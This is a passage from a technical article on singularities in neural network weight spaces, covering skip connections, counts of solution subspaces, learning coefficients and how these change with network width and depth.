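| weight decay of strength γ | c shrinks like e^(−2γt) |

The first two effects combine in a neuron q·max(0, px) with p > 0. Let s be the batch average, over examples with x > 0, of x times the derivative of the error with respect to the output. Each step then multiplies c by exactly 1 − η²s². With full gradients, s approaches zero as training converges, so c stops changing. With random batches, s keeps fluctuating. If η = 0.1 and s² is about 1, c falls to about 0.004% of its initial value in 1,000 steps.

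The weights do not necessarily collapse when the protection is lost. Nurisso and colleagues trained networks with 20 hidden neurons on a breast cancer data set. All the neurons stayed connected in training without a penalty and with an L2 penalty, which acts like weight decay. A penalty designed to favour singular weights disconnected about 18 of the 20, and an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, had a similar effect.

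The findings of Chen and colleagues are compatible with those of Nurisso and colleagues because the collapse depends on noise and finite steps, while the barrier holds under gradient flow without weight decay. Chen and colleagues also replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation without the rescaling symmetry, so c would not stay constant in their networks even under gradient flow.

### Do skip connections remove singularities?

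If singularities slow training, an architecture with fewer of them should be easier to train. Orhan and Pitkow (2017) make this argument for skip connections in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*. They distinguish singularities where a neuron is inactive, where two neurons have the same incoming weights, and where several neurons' values are linearly dependent.

A skip connection adds hᵢ to the output of neuron i, giving hᵢ + σ(w·h), where h is the previous layer's output. If w = 0, the neuron still passes on hᵢ, so its outgoing weights still matter. Two neurons with the same w have different outputs because each adds a different coordinate of h. Adding different coordinates also makes linear dependence among the neurons less likely.

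The survey *Development of Skip Connection in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2024) credits Orhan and Pitkow with confirming that skip connections reduce the slowdown caused by singularities. But faster training alone would not show that singularities had caused the slowdown, because skip connections also keep gradients from shrinking with depth. In a linear chain of ten layers with one neuron each and all weights equal to 0.1, the output's derivative with respect to any one weight is 10⁻⁹ times the input. With skip connections, each layer multiplies its input by 1 + 0.1, and the derivative is about 2.4 times the input.

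A later paper, *Beyond Skip Connection* (2024), added a module with pooling, a convolution, unpooling and a skip connection to deep convolutional networks. It looked for inactive neurons using the ratio of two measures of the size of each layer's weights, which is high when a few weights dominate. By this measure, the module moderately reduced inactivity in the shallow layers, and removing individual components showed that the skip connection mattered most. The ratio is only indirect evidence because a neuron with one large weight and many zeros can still be active.

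In blocks with two weight matrices, the skip connection bypasses the hidden neurons between them, so these neurons can still become inactive or duplicate one another. Chen and colleagues found groups of nearly identical neurons in ResNet-18, even though it has skip connections. Neurons whose outputs join a skip connection must meet stricter conditions to collapse, and the researchers believe this is why the share of distinct neurons rises and falls from layer to layer.

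## Whether larger networks have more singularities

The common claim that larger networks have more singularities, or are more likely to be at one, does not hold for every meaning of "larger" and "more". "Larger" can refer to width, depth or the number of inputs. "More" can refer to the chance that random weights are critical, the number of pieces in a set of solutions or critical points, or how far λ falls below half the number of weights. These quantities change with size in different ways, and some do not grow at all.

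### Random weights

As an earlier section showed, the critical parameters of a network with an analytic activation have measure zero. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution are therefore critical with probability zero, whatever the network's size.

Size makes no difference to the Fisher matrix of ReLU and monomial networks either, since rescaling makes it degenerate at almost every weight setting.

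The chance of being *near* a critical parameter does depend on size. In a tanh network with n neurons in one hidden layer and no biases, the critical parameters form n² + n flat pieces. One neuron has zero outgoing weights on n of these pieces, one neuron has zero incoming weights on another n, and two neurons have equal or opposite incoming weights on the remaining n(n − 1). A network with five neurons therefore has 30 pieces, and one with a hundred has 10,100.

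Suppose the network has one output and its outgoing weights are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Each weight has a 0.8% probability of lying within 0.01 of zero. The probability that at least one weight does is 8% for 10 neurons, 55% for 100 and 99.97% for 1,000. With ten outputs, each neuron has ten outgoing weights, and the probability that all ten are that small is about 10⁻²¹ for a given neuron.

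So a wide network with one output almost always starts close to some critical parameter. This has little effect, because one nearly inactive neuron out of 1,000 barely changes the directions in which the other 999 can move the function.

### Counting subspaces of solutions and critical points

In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) counted the flat pieces in the set of solutions. They assumed that the target needs exactly r hidden neurons and its weights are unique up to reordering. Their count does not cover activations with a rescaling symmetry, such as ReLU.

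When a network with three neurons exactly matches a target with two, the extra neuron can either copy the incoming weights of a target neuron or have zero outgoing weight and arbitrary incoming weights. Copying gives three arrangements for each of the two target neurons, and zero outgoing weight gives 3! = 6. The exact solutions therefore form 12 flat subspaces.

Critical points with positive loss come from networks that are too small for the target. As an earlier section showed, duplicating neurons turns a critical point of a smaller network into a set of critical points of a larger one. In the example, the smaller network has one neuron, and all three neurons in the larger network must have the same incoming weights as that neuron. There is only one way to do this, so each critical point of the one-neuron network gives one subspace of critical points.

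For general widths, let S(m, k) be the number of ways to divide m neurons into k non-empty groups. The formulas of Şimşek and colleagues are equivalent to

T(r, m) = Σₖ S(m, k)·k!/(k − r)!, summed over k from r to m,

G(s, m) = s!·S(m, s).

T counts the subspaces of exact solutions in a network with m neurons. In each subspace, the neurons form k groups, and all neurons in a group share the same incoming weights. Of these groups, r reproduce the target neurons, and in each of the others the outgoing weights add up to zero. G counts the critical subspaces that come from a single critical point of a network with s neurons.

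These are the counts for a target with six neurons, if we assume that each smaller network has exactly one critical point up to reordering:

| Network width | Subspaces of exact solutions | Critical subspaces with positive loss | Ratio of critical to exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 720 | 3,963 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 20,160 | 27,133 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 352,800 | 172,875 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8,948,697,120 | 180,727,275 | 0.02 |

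Both counts grow quickly, but the solutions soon outnumber the other critical subspaces. The other critical subspaces remain more numerous for longer when the target has many neurons. With h extra neurons and a large r, there are about r/(2(h + 1)) times as many critical subspaces from networks one neuron too small as there are solutions. If every hidden layer has the same widths, the ratio is raised to the power of the number of hidden layers, so depth increases the proportion of whichever kind is more numerous.

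Widening the network makes the solution set simpler by another measure, the number of connected pieces. At width 6 the solutions are 720 isolated points. Adding one neuron connects all the subspaces into a single piece.

Şimşek and colleagues also trained networks on data from a target with four neurons, using 50 random starting points. Networks with five neurons reached zero loss from only some of these points, while networks with 45 neurons did so consistently. This agrees with the counts, but the counts are not enough to prove the explanation, because each of these subspaces has zero volume and their number does not determine how much of weight space leads to each. The number of critical points in the smaller networks is also unknown.

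### When the count stops growing

In linear networks, adding width can also remove singularities. The table below describes linear networks with three inputs and three outputs. The strata of the fibre over the zero matrix follow Shewchuk and Bhattacharya, and λ comes from Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula with zero as the true matrix.

| Hidden width | Half the weights | λ | Strata in the fibre | Singular points of the function set |
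|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | zero matrix |
| 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 6 | matrices of rank 0 or 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.5 | 10 | none |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 13 | none |
| 5 | 15 | 4.5 | 15 | none |
| 6 | 18 | 4.5 | 16 | none |
| 100 | 300 | 4.5 | 16 | none |

From width 3 onwards, the network can compute every 3×3 matrix, so its function set is flat nine-dimensional space. The number of strata in the fibre stops growing at width 6, the first width at which both weight matrices can have rank 3 while their product is zero. λ cannot exceed 4.5, because the matrix the network computes has only nine entries. Half the number of weights keeps increasing with width, so the gap between it and λ grows without limit.

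### Solutions in a network wider than its target

Nonlinear networks show a similar gap. Suppose a tanh network has ten inputs, one output, five hidden neurons and no biases, and its target needs only two hidden neurons. By Sussmann's theorem, five neurons can compute this target only if some are inactive or duplicates. Every exact solution is therefore a subnetwork, and hence a critical parameter.

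Each neuron has 11 weights, so the network has 55, and λ would be 27.5 if the model were regular. We can find an upper bound on the true value from the solutions in which the first two neurons match the target and the other three have zero outgoing weights. These conditions fix all 22 weights of the first two neurons and the three outgoing weights of the others. The remaining 30 weights are free, so the set has codimension 25.

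If the 25 fixed weights are off by small amounts z₁, …, z₂₅, the function changes by at most a constant times the length of z. The divergence K is therefore at most C(z₁² + … + z₂₅²) for some constant C. All weights with |z| < √(ε/C) satisfy K < ε, and their volume is proportional to ε^(25/2). The volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks no faster than this, so

λ ≤ 25/2 = 12.5.

The same argument works for every extra neuron. A neuron with an outgoing weight below a multiple of √ε changes K by at most a multiple of ε, whatever its incoming weights are. Each extra neuron therefore adds 5.5 to half the weight count but at most 0.5 to λ. At width 100, half the weight count is 550 and λ is at most 60.

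*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives a formula for the bound at points where the extra neurons' incoming weights are zero too. For this network the formula also gives 12.5, so the bound is no smaller there.

Other solutions are less degenerate. Suppose all three extra neurons duplicate the first target neuron, and the four outgoing weights have the same sign. The Jacobian then has rank 22. Three directions move outgoing weight between the duplicates and leave the function unchanged. The remaining 30 directions separate the duplicates, and K rises as the fourth power of distance along them. The local λ is 22/2 + 30/4 = 18.5, so Bayesian learning favours solutions with inactive neurons over these duplicates.

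Gradient training can reach both kinds. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 networks, each with ten hidden neurons, on a target network with four, using an activation for which they had proved that all exact solutions have this form. All 50 had final losses below 10⁻¹⁶. The 500 hidden neurons were either copies of target neurons or members of groups whose outgoing weights cancelled, including 34 single neurons with zero outgoing weight.

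### Do singularities still matter in very wide networks?

A common objection is that singularities stop mattering in very wide networks. In one infinite-width limit, the weights stay close to their starting values, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Such a model is regular if its features are independent.

Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, argues that whether larger networks have more singularities depends on how one takes the limit. He compares two ways of training a tanh network with one hidden layer when the true function is zero. One learns only the outgoing weights and keeps the incoming weights at random values, while the other learns both.

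With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, the first method learns a million weights and has λ = 500,000. The second learns two million weights, yet its λ is at most about 13,737. Setting all the outgoing weights to zero would only give the bound 500,000 again. The bound of about 13,737 comes from points where the incoming weights are small as well.

We can see why in a network with one input, one output and H neurons. Since tanh has only odd powers in its Taylor series, the network computes

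Σ_s c_s x^s (a₁b₁^s + … + a_H b_H^s), summed over odd s,

for some constants c_s. Suppose we restrict all the incoming weights to size β, which multiplies the volume by about β^H. Terms with β^s below √ε are then small enough without further conditions. Each other term imposes one condition on the outgoing weights, which multiplies the volume by about √ε/β^s.

If the first k odd powers impose conditions, then 1 + 3 + … + (2k − 1) = k², so the total volume is about

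β^(H − k²)·ε^(k/2).

When H = k², the powers of β cancel and leave ε^(√H/2), so λ is at most √H/2. The exact value in this case is known:

λ = (H + q² + q)/(4q + 2), where q is √H rounded down.

For H = 2 this gives 2/3, the value found earlier for two tanh neurons. For 100 neurons it gives 5, while half the number of weights is 100. With more inputs there are more terms of each degree, so λ is not as far below half the number of weights. For M inputs and a fixed number of outputs, Watanabe proves that λ grows at most like H^(M/(M+1)).

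These results support his conclusion that width alone does not make singularities irrelevant, but they cover only Bayesian learning when the true function is zero, and the λ/n law for the error requires far more examples than hidden neurons. The advantage also depends on the number of outputs, since with one output and many inputs his bound is no lower than the λ for fixed incoming weights.

### Hidden symmetries in random ReLU networks

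ReLU networks need a separate answer because hidden symmetries can occupy regions of positive volume. In 2023 Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often random weights fall in such regions. Their networks had one output, the same width (5, 10 or 15) for the input and every hidden layer, and a depth of 4, 5 or 6 layers of weights.

For each architecture they drew 5,000 weight settings. The weights came from normal distributions with the usual variance for initialising ReLU networks, and the biases had variance 0.01. They computed the rank of the Jacobian on normally distributed inputs, using 100 times as many inputs as the largest possible rank. For width 5 and depth 4, the largest possible rank is 80, so they used 8,000 inputs.

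These are the shares of weight settings that reached the largest possible functional dimension:

| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries therefore became more common with depth, and rarer when width and input dimension grew together. But when Grigsby and colleagues kept the number of inputs at 5 and widened only the hidden layers, the share with full dimension fell slightly.

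They offer two possible explanations, which need further study. With more input dimensions, the boundaries of two neurons may be more likely to cross, since a bent boundary would have to curve away from the other in every dimension to avoid it. Depth makes the activity of individual neurons more variable, so more neurons may switch off or hide what earlier layers do.

In networks that often reached full dimension, the common shortfalls were spaced apart by about the width of the network, which remains unexplained. A neuron that is always off should lower the dimension by twice the width, and two neurons in consecutive layers that are never on together should lower it by one, so neither mechanism accounts for the spacing.

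A rank computed on finitely many inputs may underestimate the true rank but cannot exceed it, so the observed cases of full dimension are certain, while some of the apparent shortfalls might disappear with other inputs. Grigsby and colleagues checked that the number of inputs did not affect their conclusions. A shortfall of one dimension counts the same in the percentages as a shortfall of hundreds, so they do not measure how much redundancy a network has. The experiment covers only small, untrained networks.

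### Exact fits to a fixed data set

Some results seem to show that wide networks have fewer singularities. These results concern the weights that fit a finite list of examples, rather than the weights that compute the target on every possible input.

Suppose a tanh network has N weights and one output, and we want it to match k labels exactly, with k < N. Sard's theorem implies that the lists of labels the network can produce at weights with batch rank below k have zero volume among all lists. For any other list, every exact fit has batch rank k, so the exact fits, if there are any, form a smooth manifold of dimension N − k.

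For ReLU networks, the solution set can have kinks where a neuron switches on or off at one of the inputs. But Grillo and Montúfar cite a result of Karhadkar and colleagues that, in moderately wide ReLU networks, most patterns of which neurons are on for which examples belong to regions of weight space with full batch rank, where the rank equals the number of examples. The batch functional dimension also depends on the inputs. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) reports experiments in which it could reach its maximum when the inputs were corrupted or highly random.

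Full batch rank helps training because any critical point of the squared error with batch rank k fits all the examples exactly, by the same argument as for function sets that fill an open region. Grigsby and colleagues also cite a theorem that, for smooth activations and under a condition of this kind, gradient descent converges to an exact fit near its starting point. This may be another reason why very wide networks succeed from almost every starting point.

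This is consistent with the result that every exact solution is degenerate when a network is wider than its target, as the five-neuron tanh network shows. At a solution with three inactive neurons whose incoming weights are generic, the function can move in 25 independent directions, compared with 55 at typical weights. On 20 generic inputs, the batch rank is still full, at 20. Near this solution, the exact fits to those inputs form a smooth manifold of dimension 55 − 20 = 35, which contains the 30-dimensional piece of the fibre.

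With 40 examples, the batch rank at the same solution is at most 25, so it is no longer full. If the labels come from the target without noise, the exact fits include the 30-dimensional piece of the fibre, although 55 − 40 would give only 15 dimensions. If noise is added, the labels are almost surely not among the exceptional lists in Sard's theorem. Any exact fits then form a smooth 15-dimensional manifold, but they fit the noise, so they do not compute the target.

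A smooth set of solutions can still be degenerate in Watanabe's sense, because the weights can move along it without changing any output on the data.

### Measurements of λ against size

Few studies have measured how λ changes with the size of trained networks. Cullen and colleagues estimated λ for the networks of squaring neurons that learn modular addition, and found that it rose in proportion to the width, even though networks of every width eventually generalised. They conclude that the wider networks are not simply the small solution with redundant neurons added.

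Growth in λ alone does not show that wider networks use their additional neurons, because inactive neurons can also increase λ. Much stronger evidence would be an increase per added neuron close to that of a generic active neuron. Strict proportionality between λ and width also supports this reading, since a fixed solution with idle neurons would give a straight line that does not pass through zero.

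In the linear networks that Lakkapragada trained, each additional hidden neuron raised the rank of the learned matrix, so the task became more complex as the network grew. His rising estimates therefore do not show what happens when only the network grows.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* estimates λ in Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The sampler's step size differs between model sizes, which makes it hard to compare the estimates across sizes. Nobody knows the true λ of large transformers, so we cannot correct for this.

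### What "more likely" can mean

The claim that larger networks are more likely to be singular can be correct if it refers to learned weights. Suppose a tanh network with one hidden layer learns by Bayesian updating from noisy outputs of a target with two neurons. The weights are bounded, and the prior is positive throughout the allowed region, which includes some exact solutions. As the number of examples grows, the posterior concentrates around these solutions.

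If the network has two hidden neurons, none of these solutions is critical, so the probability of being within a small fixed distance of a critical parameter tends to zero. If it has three or more, all of them are critical and the probability tends to one. The limit depends on whether the network is wider than the target requires, so it is the same for 3 neurons as for 300.

We can also use the learning coefficients to see which critical parameters are likely. In some solutions for the five-neuron network, three neurons are inactive, while in others these three duplicate one target neuron with outgoing weights of the same sign. The ratio of the posterior probability near a typical solution of the first kind to that near a solution of the second kind grows like n⁶, because their values of λ differ by 6.

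No similar theorem covers gradient descent, where the outcome also depends on the starting weights and the noise. If no smaller network computes the target exactly, as is probably the case for most real data, the argument does not show that the solutions must be critical, whatever the width.
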